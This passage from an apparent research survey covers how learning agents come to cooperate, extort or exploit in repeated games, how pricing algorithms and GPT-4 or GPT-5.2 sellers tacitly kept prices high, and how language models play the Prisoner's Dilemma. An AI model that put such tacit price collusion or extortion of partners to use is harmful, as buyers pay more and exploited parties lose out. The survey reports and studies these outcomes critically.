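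A player's own r determines whether its partner gains by cooperating, but not whether the player itself does. An independent learner follows the gradient, the direction of change that raises its payoff fastest while its partner stays the same. The gradient leaves out any effect on what the partner will learn, so following it does nothing to preserve the responsiveness that could have taught the partner to cooperate.

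Even so, independent learners do not always end up defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners that all played one another and updated at the same time. When all had the same learning rate, so that they took equally large steps for a given gradient, the population ended at Always Defect. When the rates varied from 0.01 to 0.39 around the same average, it ended near Generous Tit for Tat, with almost the highest possible payoffs.

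The difference comes from the order in which the two probabilities fall. The gradient changes q in proportion to how often partners defect and p in proportion to how often they cooperate, so as defection spreads, q soon drops to its minimum while p changes more slowly. Slow learners still have their high initial p at that point, and if there are enough of them, cooperating becomes profitable again. These learners knew their gradients exactly and could respond only to a partner's last move, so the result may not carry over to noisier learning. But it shows that selfish, short-sighted learning can lead to cooperation without any change in the game.

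Learners' initial reward estimates can matter as much as their learning speed. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies learners that, like the agents in Gathering, estimate the future reward from each action. It proves that if the estimates start high enough and change slowly enough, the learners move from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates with itself. The research on pricing algorithms studies the same kind of learner.

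### Anticipating the other player's learning

Foerster and colleagues designed a method that includes the effect independent learners leave out. They called it LOLA, for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. A LOLA agent maximises the reward it would get after the other player's next learning step, which it assumes will be an ordinary selfish one. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that define the two players' strategies, V₁ and V₂ for their expected total rewards, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the rates of change as θ₁ and θ₂ vary. Player 1 then changes θ₁ by

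δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ is the size of its own step and η the assumed size of the other player's.

The first term is the independent learner's update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much player 1 would gain from a change in player 2's strategy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 1 can alter the direction in which player 2 learns. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 gains when player 2 cooperates more, and raising player 1's own r makes cooperation more rewarding for player 2. The second term therefore pushes player 1 towards reciprocity.

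Two LOLA agents learned to play something close to Tit for Tat, whereas independent learners defected. LOLA also earned the highest average reward in a round-robin Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against other learning methods. Foerster and colleagues found that either player gained by switching from independent learning to LOLA, but neither gained further by also trying to anticipate the other's LOLA update. LOLA agents also cooperated in a more complicated grid game, even when each had to estimate the other's strategy from its behaviour.

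LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary selfish learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces some of LOLA's failures to the same cause, with both agents persisting because each expects the other to give way.

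LOLA also looks only a short way ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, a learner that treats a whole repeated game as a single move. It chooses a strategy, the other player updates in response, and it chooses again, for 100 updates. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to make the choices that earn the most over the whole sequence. M-FOS needs no model of how the other player learns. It discovered extortion when it trained against independent learners, and it also learned to exploit LOLA. LOLA's apparent stability therefore held only against the alternatives that Foerster and colleagues had tried.

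To get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, Lu and colleagues had to train them first against only independent learners and then increasingly against each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why this schedule works. A learning-aware agent, which accounts for how its behaviour changes what others learn, profits from extorting an independent learner. An extorter rewards extra cooperation, so when two extorters that are still learning meet, each gains by cooperating more, and extortion gives way to cooperation.

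Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents need some simple learners among their training partners to learn to cooperate. Agents trained with both independent learners and one another learned to cooperate, even when they started by defecting unconditionally, while a group of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. Such agents update too slowly to see one another learn during the stretch of play they observe, so they get no evidence that reciprocity could change a partner's behaviour.

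The same analysis accounts for LOLA's results. LOLA simulates an independent learner that starts from the other agent's actual strategy. With a few simulated steps, this learner still resembles the other LOLA agent, and two LOLA agents learn to cooperate. With many steps, it becomes a less accurate model of the other agent, so both agents learn to extort. They then earn little from each other, but when Meulemans and colleagues trained a new independent learner against one of these extorting strategies, the learner gave in.

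Small differences between methods can also reverse the result. Meulemans and colleagues gave agents a network that could use the history of many games and trained them in the mixed group. With the same network, their own update rule produced cooperation, while the M-FOS rule, which gives too much weight to reward in the current game compared with later ones, produced defection. In CleanUp-lite, two agents share an orchard that yields apples only while someone cleans a river. Agents trained with the new rule got independent learners to do more than their share of the cleaning. The independent learners still earned more with these agents than with agents trained by other methods, so an exploited agent can be better off than it would be in a conflict.

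### Cooperation from a mixture of partners

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary training could produce the same effect, with no special rule for shaping others. It used sequence models, which are networks that choose each move from the whole history of the current game. Language models are also sequence models, but these were tiny by comparison, with 128 units of memory. Each game lasted 100 rounds.

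An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. It could tell which kind of partner it had only from the partner's moves.

Weis and colleagues trained the agents in two ways. The first was advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning method in which each agent independently maximises its own reward. In the second, the network learned to predict the next action, observation and reward. The agent used these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead, favoured the moves that led to more reward, and then trained on the new games. It repeated this cycle 30 times. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both methods.

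The researchers then changed the training in two ways, and the agents learned to defect in both cases. In the first, the researchers removed the fixed strategies, so each agent trained only against another learner. In the second, they kept the fixed strategies but told each agent its partner's identity at the start, giving it either the full strategy of a fixed partner or a label showing that the partner was another learner. For the agents that simulated ahead, removing the fixed strategies also changed the data for their initial training, so their defection may not be due to the change in partners alone. But the actor-critic agents had no such initial training, and they also defected when the fixed strategies were removed.

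To explain the pattern, Weis and colleagues took the process apart.

1. **Adaptation.** They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out each partner's strategy during a game and settle on the best reply, with no change to the network itself.
2. **Extortion.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make the frozen one cooperate on unfair terms, because a player that always looks for its best reply will cooperate if the other makes defection costly enough.
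3. **Cooperation.** They let two of the extorting agents train against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and training then reinforced the change from one game to the next.

In the mixed group, all three processes occur together. The fixed strategies keep the agents adapting, adaptation makes them vulnerable to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion leads to cooperation. Revealing the partner's identity prevents the first step. An agent that knows it faces a learner can keep a separate strategy for learners and doesn't need to adapt during the game, so its partner has no adaptation to influence.

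The evidence for the chain is stronger for the agents that simulated ahead than for the actor-critic agents. In the second step, the agents that simulated ahead earned about 0.9 points a round from the frozen agent and the actor-critic agents earned about 1.25, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues suspect that the actor-critic agents had found a way to exploit that particular frozen agent that was more complicated than plain extortion. In the third step, the actor-critic agents at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they fell back into defection.

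The comparisons change the training partners and the available information but keep the learning method the same, so they show clearly that partners and information can decide the outcome. This is relevant to language models, which also adapt to what they read during a conversation and learn from examples of many kinds of behaviour, and Weis and colleagues see that as a route to cooperative AI. But cooperation in their experiment depended on the agents being open to extortion, and more capable agents might learn to recognise and resist it. The trained agents also mostly defected when a partner turned out to be a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate.

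The label for a learning agent gave no information about how that agent would behave. Information about a partner's intentions or commitments could have a different effect, so this result doesn't show that AI systems should hide their identities from one another.

### Changing the reward

A more direct way to get cooperation is to change what the agents are rewarded for. Inequity aversion, an idea from behavioural economics, subtracts a penalty when an agent earns less than others and another when it earns more. With two players, an agent's adjusted reward is

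own reward − α × (amount it is behind) − β × (amount it is ahead).

Exploiting a cooperator normally earns 2 points and leaves the victim with −1, a gap of 3, so the adjusted reward is 2 − 3β. If β is above 1/3, this is less than the 1 point from mutual cooperation, so exploiting a cooperator no longer brings a gain. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/5. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in both cases, because a player who cooperates alone still earns less than by defecting and is now also penalized for being behind. The adjusted game is a Stag Hunt, in which learners can still end up at mutual defection.

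Edward Hughes and colleagues introduced this kind of reward to sequential social dilemmas in 2018 and reported that it improved cooperation in Cleanup (a larger relative of CleanUp-lite) and Harvest (a shared orchard like the one described earlier). In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) added concern for the other agents' total reward to concern for equality. In the same two games, their agents collected more reward as a group and shared it more equally than either selfish or inequity-averse agents. Altruism led agents to contribute to the common good, and fairness made those contributions mutual.

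Such methods can be sensitive to the exact payoffs. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods in a Prisoner's Dilemma before and after multiplying the payoffs by a constant. Inequity aversion failed to produce cooperation in either case. A method in which agents learn to reward one another for good behaviour succeeded before the change and failed after it. The paper proposes that agents instead exchange the differences between their rewards. In the simplest case, a defector that has earned 2 from a victim left with −1 gives the victim the difference of 3, which swaps their payoffs. An agent then never gains by exploiting others, whatever the scale of the payoffs. The method works only if every agent takes part and reports its rewards truthfully, which a selfish agent would have reason not to do.

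None of these experiments shows selfish agents choosing to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because although the scores on the original scale still form one, the agents learn from different rewards. The results show that designers can build agents that cooperate if they control the agents' rewards and want cooperation. This is even clearer in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), where an AI coding agent improved the process by which a language model writes programs for Cleanup and Gathering, with one program controlling all the agents. Total reward per step in Cleanup rose from 1.93 to about 3.2 with one of the models. The coding agent introduced rotating cleaning duties when the goal was to help the worst-off agent, but never when the goal was total reward. Gallego notes that this is joint optimisation and not an equilibrium among self-interested agents.

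Designers working for different owners may not all want cooperation, but McAvoy and colleagues provide some evidence that even an owner who cares only about its own agent's score has reason to build a fair one. They paired a selfish learner with one that follows a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. The second learner mostly tries to raise the sum of the two players' payoffs when those payoffs are close, and mostly tries to narrow the gap when they are far apart.

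One fair learner was enough to turn widespread defection into widespread cooperation. If both players start out always defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner tries to raise their total and begins to cooperate occasionally. It loses points at first, but once it cooperates mainly in response to cooperation, the selfish learner gains by cooperating too. The fair learner also helped in games where the best outcome requires taking turns. In one such game, with no temptation to defect, more than 99 percent of pairs of selfish learners settled on 1 point each, while more than 99 percent of pairs with one fair learner learned to take turns and earned 1.25 each.

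McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, so that more successful rules spread. Selfish learning was displaced in many of the games when players changed rules much more slowly than strategies, because a fair learner then had time to change its partner's behavior. Selfish learning did better when rules and strategies changed at similar speeds. In a Stag Hunt, even two fair learners could get stuck at the worse equilibrium.

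This argument for fairness should appeal to a selfish owner, but the competition had only two rules. An extorter can earn more than a fair share against an independent learner, so an owner who expected to meet many such learners might prefer to build an extorter. The fair rule also requires knowing the other player's payoffs, which a rival may not want to reveal.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid that last requirement. Its agent estimates the other player's reward as the reward it would receive in that player's position. It learns one policy that adds this estimate to its own reward and another that subtracts it, and switches between them according to how cooperative the other player is. A single agent of this kind induced standard learners to cooperate where they would otherwise have defected. The estimate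 works here because both players have the same available actions and the same kind of incentives. So far the method covers only two players.

### Meeting unfamiliar partners

If training partners affect behaviour this much, an agent that cooperates in training may not cooperate with strangers. According to Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, an agent facing strangers would need to cooperate with those that reciprocate, resist those that exploit, and adjust to unfamiliar conventions. They regard exposing agents to sufficiently varied behaviour in training as a central difficulty.

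Melting Pot, a collection of games from DeepMind, tests this ability. Researchers train a group of agents in one of the games by any method, then place some of them among agents they have never met and measure how much reward the trained agents earn. In a public contest in 2023, several entries beat the organisers' baselines. However, the winner reportedly used hand-written rules for the particular games. If so, its score is weak evidence that learned cooperation extends to strangers. Agents can also earn a high reward by exploiting the strangers, so the score alone does not measure willingness to cooperate.

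A tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of partner and game matters for the methods described above. Its new entrant, DUOS, was a learning rule that was itself learned. After each match, a network uses what happened to update the agent's strategy. Lee and colleagues trained this network to maximise the agent's reward over 100 matches and tested it over 50 matches of 20 rounds each.

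In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS exploited an independent learner but cooperated with a copy of itself. By the end, the independent learner cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4 percent. When DUOS played its final strategy from the beginning, the independent learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds, so the exploitation depended on how DUOS changed its behaviour over time. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8 percent of the final rounds. This is weaker evidence that self-interested agents would cooperate, because when DUOS trained against a copy, Lee and colleagues credited each side with the average of the two rewards, which mutual cooperation maximises in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

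The table shows scores for the four methods tested in all five games. In each game, 1 is the best score of any method tested and 0 is the worst. Shaper is another method that learns to influence its partner over many games. Matching Pennies is a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Coin Game is a grid game in which taking the other player's coins reduces the other player's score.

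| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Matching Pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Shaper | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Independent learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

No method did best in every game. M-FOS came first in Stag Hunt but last in Chicken, where even the independent learner did far better. DUOS won the Prisoner's Dilemma although it scored less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, much as Tit for Tat had done in Axelrod's tournaments. Lee and colleagues excluded two methods that failed their reproduction checks, and Shaper fell slightly short of its published result in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

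The results in Chicken bear most directly on conflict. Each player can swerve or drive straight, and both get the worst payoff if neither swerves. M-FOS and Shaper drove straight against DUOS, which did not give way, so they mostly crashed. M-FOS and Shaper also had the two lowest scores against their own copies. Lee and colleagues suggest this happened because the two methods had trained only against independent learners, which taught them mainly to exploit. An independent learner gives way when that is its best reply, so driving straight had worked in training. Against another player that had also learned to drive straight, it led to a crash.

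## Pricing algorithms that learn to avoid price wars

Two shops that sell similar goods face a repeated dilemma. Each can win customers by undercutting the other, but if both do so, both earn less than if they had kept their prices high. Undercutting is defection and keeping prices high is cooperation, though only between the sellers and at the buyers' expense. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements to keep prices high. It is much less effective against what economists call tacit collusion, where sellers reach the same result without an agreement.

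*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reduces a standard model of such a market to two prices. Each unit costs 1 to make. When both sellers charge the competitive price of 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone. Their combined profit is highest when both charge the monopoly price of 1.93. The table gives one seller's profit per period.

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
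|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.93 | 0.338 (R) | 0.118 (S) |
| Charge 1.47 | 0.368 (T) | 0.223 (P) |

This is a mild Prisoner's Dilemma. Two Grim players could sustain the high price at any delta above (T − R)/(T − P), which is about 0.21. Almost any real firm is more patient than that, but a learning algorithm still has to find such a strategy.

### Sellers that learn from scratch

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple algorithms would find one. Their two sellers chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. Each seller used Q-learning, the method behind the agents in Gathering, but with a table in place of a neural network. The table held an estimate of the long-run profit from each price after each of the 225 possible pairs of last-period prices.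 After every period the seller updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period).

Here α is the learning rate, which was 0.15 in the most closely studied case, and δ was 0.95. The sellers first chose prices at random, then experimented less over time. They knew nothing about the market and could not communicate. A session ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

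These learners almost always ended with prices above the competitive level, although independent learners in the previous experiments often ended up defecting. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the monopoly profit, their profits averaged between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the settings. In the main case, the average was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Sellers that could not remember past prices earned little more than the competitive profit, and so did sellers with a delta of 0.35. High prices therefore seemed to depend on sellers being able to respond to a rival and giving weight to how its response would affect their future profits.

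The researchers then forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period, and let both return to their learned strategies. The rival cut its own price in the next period. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Undercutting reduced the first seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

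Nobody had programmed the sellers to retaliate or to return to high prices. They never learned Grim. Calvano and colleagues explain that with Grim, one seller would sooner or later have undercut the other while experimenting, and both would have been stuck with low prices. Experimentation acted like the noise in the noisy tournaments and favoured strategies that could resume cooperation.

### Speed, settings and rival algorithms

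With mid-range settings, strategies took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that with a discount factor (delta) of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1 percent of the total value a seller places on its profits. During those 165 periods, the sellers are still choosing prices almost entirely at random.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They point out that profits begin to rise well before the strategies settle, that firms could train their algorithms before using them, and that faster algorithms exist. They also paired trained sellers with new partners. The profit measure fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, but recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Den Boer and colleagues reply that this recovery still takes far longer than 165 periods, and that a firm cannot learn what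 its customers will pay without selling to them.

The objection holds for this algorithm, even though the figure of 165 depends on taking the delta of 0.95 literally. A realistic delta would be much closer to 1, because a shop that changes its prices every hour would reach period 165 in a week, and no shop ignores its profits after a week. But when den Boer and colleagues moved delta towards 1 in the two-price market, the share of pairs learning a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero.

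They also object to the set of prices the sellers could choose from. Most of the 15 prices are above the competitive one, so two sellers choosing at random earn 26 percent more than the competitive profit. This explains the early profits, but not why prices stay high after experimentation ends. The number of available prices also affected the results in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, a 2021 study of sellers that take turns setting prices. The algorithms reached collusive equilibria when there were few prices, but with more prices they increasingly fell into cycles that still kept prices above the competitive level.

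A firm might also do better with different software. Den Boer and colleagues compared Q-learning with Exp3, a standard method that gradually favours the prices that have earned the most and keeps no record of what the rival charged. With a delta of 0.9999, and on the same scale from competitive to monopoly profit, two Q-learners earned 0.49 each and two Exp3 sellers earned 0.37 each. When a Q-learner faced an Exp3 seller, the Exp3 seller earned 0.62 and the Q-learner 0.26. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which choosing Exp3 is defection. The final version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to adopt the same Q-learning algorithm at the same moment and with the same settings.

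### Do the sellers really punish?

High prices can also persist because the sellers have failed to discover that undercutting pays. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes how this can happen without any threat, when the errors in two algorithms' profit estimates become linked and lead both back to high prices. In the two-price market of den Boer and colleagues, 41 percent of pairs learned win-stay lose-shift, which punishes undercutting, and 2.4 percent learned Grim. About half settled on pairs of strategies that were not in equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so retaliation that makes undercutting unprofitable cannot explain all of the high pricing.

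In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) examined the 15-price market in more detail. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms, switched off learning and repeated the forced price cut. The original result held up. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and undercutting for one period lost money in 92 percent of them. But a forced price increase provoked the same response in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same level or cycle from all 225 possible starting points, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

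This recovery does not rule out punishment. Two win-stay lose-shift players also return to cooperation from every starting point, and with the two-price payoffs they are in equilibrium. A more damaging finding is that a seller could raise its profit by 17.5 percent on average by following the best possible plan against its rival's fixed strategy, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed exactly. The gain was 10.4 percent in five pairs trained until their strategies settled, as in the original study. Calvano and colleagues had found both sellers playing best replies in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this earlier check covered only a single price change followed by a return to the old strategy, while theirs allowed any sequence of changes.

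The sellers do retaliate, and a seller that undercuts once usually loses by it. But the retaliation would not deter a rival that could plan several moves ahead, at least until the retaliating seller learned to respond differently. A more capable algorithm might therefore have undermined the high prices that these simple ones sustained. Those prices also largely depended on the sellers having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different training runs, prices fell from 67 percent of the way between competitive and monopoly levels to 13 percent.

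### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect in real markets. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for abrupt, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

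Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that do not. A station might buy it because local competition is changing, which could affect its margin even without the software. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted which stations adopted the software using decisions made at each brand's headquarters, which depend less on local conditions.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 9 percent, but only at gas stations with local competitors. They then looked at markets with exactly two stations.

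| Stations adopting | Change in the market's average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | +28% |

Margins did not rise for local monopolists or for stations that adopted the software when their rivals had not. They should have risen if the software only helped stations predict demand. The pattern is consistent with software that reduces competition when rivals also use such software.

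However, the study measured margins, not strategies. Nobody outside the firms knows whether the stations' algorithms learned to retaliate, followed a programmer's rule for matching rivals' prices, or came from the same supplier. The study also inferred adoption from pricing behaviour, so a station that changed its pricing for another reason could count as an adopter. The petrol data are the best evidence that such effects occur outside simulations, but they cannot confirm that the mechanism is the one in Calvano's experiment.

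### Language models as sellers

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models, because they are already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of sellers run by OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each model received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, retaliation, or that the competitor was also a machine.

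The researchers compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and the other noted that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first produced near-monopoly profits. The researchers also tried adding to the second version that earlier profits are better than later ones. This should weaken a rational seller's reason to cooperate, but the average price barely changed (1.685 against 1.689).

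The models' notes sometimes contained warnings against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with one of these warnings and had it set its price again. The warnings raised its price by 0.039 on average, while notes about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars, so avoiding them is probably only part of the explanation for the models' pricing.

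Actual retaliation was weak. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, the models cut theirs in the next period by an average of only about 0.002 under the instructions that mentioned undercutting, and about 0.01 under the other instructions. Suppose both sellers charge 1.69, roughly the average price under the instructions that mentioned undercutting. If the rival's response is that small, a seller that permanently cuts its price to 1.58 gains nearly 5 percent in profit, even after the rival has fully adjusted. The models may have reacted more sharply to large cuts than this average suggests. But on these figures, prices stayed up more because of what the models expected from a rival, or simply their caution, than because of anything the rival did.

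When the two sellers had different instructions, the one told about undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival. Both still priced above the competitive level. An owner may therefore gain by giving its model more aggressive instructions, even though the sellers earned more in total when neither had such instructions.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced near-monopoly profits with GPT-4. The newer model's average profit was 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The more capable model therefore still kept prices high, but its profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's. Two models are too few to show how collusion changes with ability.

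*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies pair identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real firms use different models, instructions and information. The mixed instructions in Fish's experiment cover only a small part of that variety.

### When cooperation harms others

Mutual cooperation in the tournaments benefited every player, but cooperation between sellers in a market also affects buyers, who are not players. In the two-price example, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises the sellers' combined profit by 0.23 per period and lowers the buyers' surplus, the value they get from their purchases beyond what they pay, by 0.39. Buyers lose about 1.7 times what sellers gain because some buyers stop purchasing at the higher price.

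Sellers can also cooperate without matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models sold several products and divided the markets between them without communicating. When models can communicate, they may also use communication to collude. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models colluded through other channels.

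Pricing algorithms that learn to avoid price wars are cooperating successfully, as measured by their own rewards. Obstacles to cooperation, such as unfamiliar partners and incompatible habits, can keep agents in a harmful conflict, but here they protect buyers because the conflict keeps prices low. Training AI systems to cooperate with any stranger could remove that protection, unless it also taught them to consider people outside the game.

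## Language models in repeated two-player games

In the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues, language models chose one price at a time. Researchers have tested models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in the same way, by sending the rules and the match history before every round and asking for a move. Researchers can also ask a model once for a complete strategy in words, turn it into a computer program, and let the program play.

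Asking a model for each move shows how it reacts to a particular partner as the match develops, and the model can give its reasons. But every move requires another call to the model, so researchers tend to run short matches and few repetitions. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, cite evidence that models asked for single moves miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying them. If the model instead writes its strategy as a program, the program can play thousands of rounds with very little computation, and people can read and test it before they use it. The program shows what play the model recommends in advance, but not how the model would respond to situations the program does not cover.

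### GPT-4 and its successors

In one of the first broad tests, *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models play 144 different two-player games for ten rounds each, choosing one move at a time. These models are now several generations old. GPT-4 scored best overall. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, it began by cooperating but never cooperated again once the other player defected, even if that player then cooperated in every remaining round.

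GPT-4's defection was consistent with standard game theory, since defection is the equilibrium when both players know that the match lasts ten rounds. GPT-4 earned 10 points a round by exploiting a partner that kept cooperating. The partner earned nothing, so the pair's total was 10 points a round, compared with 16 if both had cooperated. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

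GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. If they chose the same option, the player who preferred it got 10 points and the other got 7. Otherwise, both got nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. Against a program that alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it averaged 5 points a round when it could have averaged 8.5 by alternating. It could predict the program's next move from round 5 onwards but did not use this to choose its own. When the researchers made it state a prediction before choosing, it began to alternate. The same change improved its coordination with people in an experiment with 195 participants.

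Later models have partly overcome this weakness. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), GPT-4o reached moderate coordination by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination. But players can coordinate without sharing the benefits. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested four openly available models in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* and found that pairs usually settled on the first player's preferred option and stayed there. That option also came first in the prompt, which may be why the models picked it.

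GPT-4 was unusually harsh in the Prisoner's Dilemma for a model of its time. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 all cooperated more than people do.

### Differences between companies

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) compared models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven tournaments. Six began with two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten hand-written strategies, including Tit for Tat, Grim and a program that guessed its opponent's strategy and chose the best reply. In each of five phases, every player faced every other player, and strategies with higher average scores could gain copies for the next phase. The prompt included the usual payoffs, the match history, the chance that the match would end after each round, and instructions to maximise total score and explain the reasoning before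 each move. The tournaments produced 31,949 decisions with stated reasons.

Each round had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of being the last, so the continuation probability was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Steady mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium at 0.9 and 0.75 but not at 0.25, because that is below even Grim's threshold. The table shows how often each company's model cooperated. The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and, in the last tournament only, Claude 3 Haiku.

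| Tournament | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 63% | 81% | |
| Older models, 25% | 47% | 80% | |
| Newer models, 10% | 85% | 88% | |
| Newer models, 25% | 77% | 87% | |
| Newer models, 75% | 2% | 96% | |
| Newer models, 10%, random player reintroduced each phase | 84% | 87% | |
| Mostly language models, 10% | 93% | 96% | 96% |

The two newer models behaved similarly in long matches but in opposite ways in very short ones. When matches had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini almost always defected, while GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated and disappeared after two phases. Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat, which also opens with a defection, ended up with all 24 places. Gemini had responded correctly to its incentives, but the resulting population was in constant conflict, and its members, with nobody left to exploit,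 earned about 1 point a round.

The last tournament began with four copies each of the three language models, the strategy-guessing program and a player that moved at random. In the round after an opponent exploited it, Claude cooperated 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Gemini. Gemini and the guessing program finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

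Payne and Alloui-Cros describe each model's pattern of responses as a strategic fingerprint. They suggest that Gemini cooperated more in the last tournament because it realised that its opponents were not simple programs. But the prompt did not identify the opponents, and a simpler explanation is that these opponents cooperated more. A model's fingerprint also depends partly on its opponents. After being exploited, GPT-4o mini cooperated only 16 percent of the time in the earlier tournament with the same chance of ending, a third of its rate in the last tournament.

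The models' survival is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Because the researchers rounded the number of copies, a strategy with two copies had to score about 12 percent above average to gain a third, and lost one only if it scored more than 13 percent below average. With the newer models and a 25 percent chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy in five phases, and even the random player kept both of its copies. In the six tournaments with twelve strategies, the language models ranked between fourth and ninth on points. The researchers also ran each tournament only once. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports that language models matched the best of 240 classical strategies, but its results do not identify the models and are inconsistent about whether people or models adapt faster.

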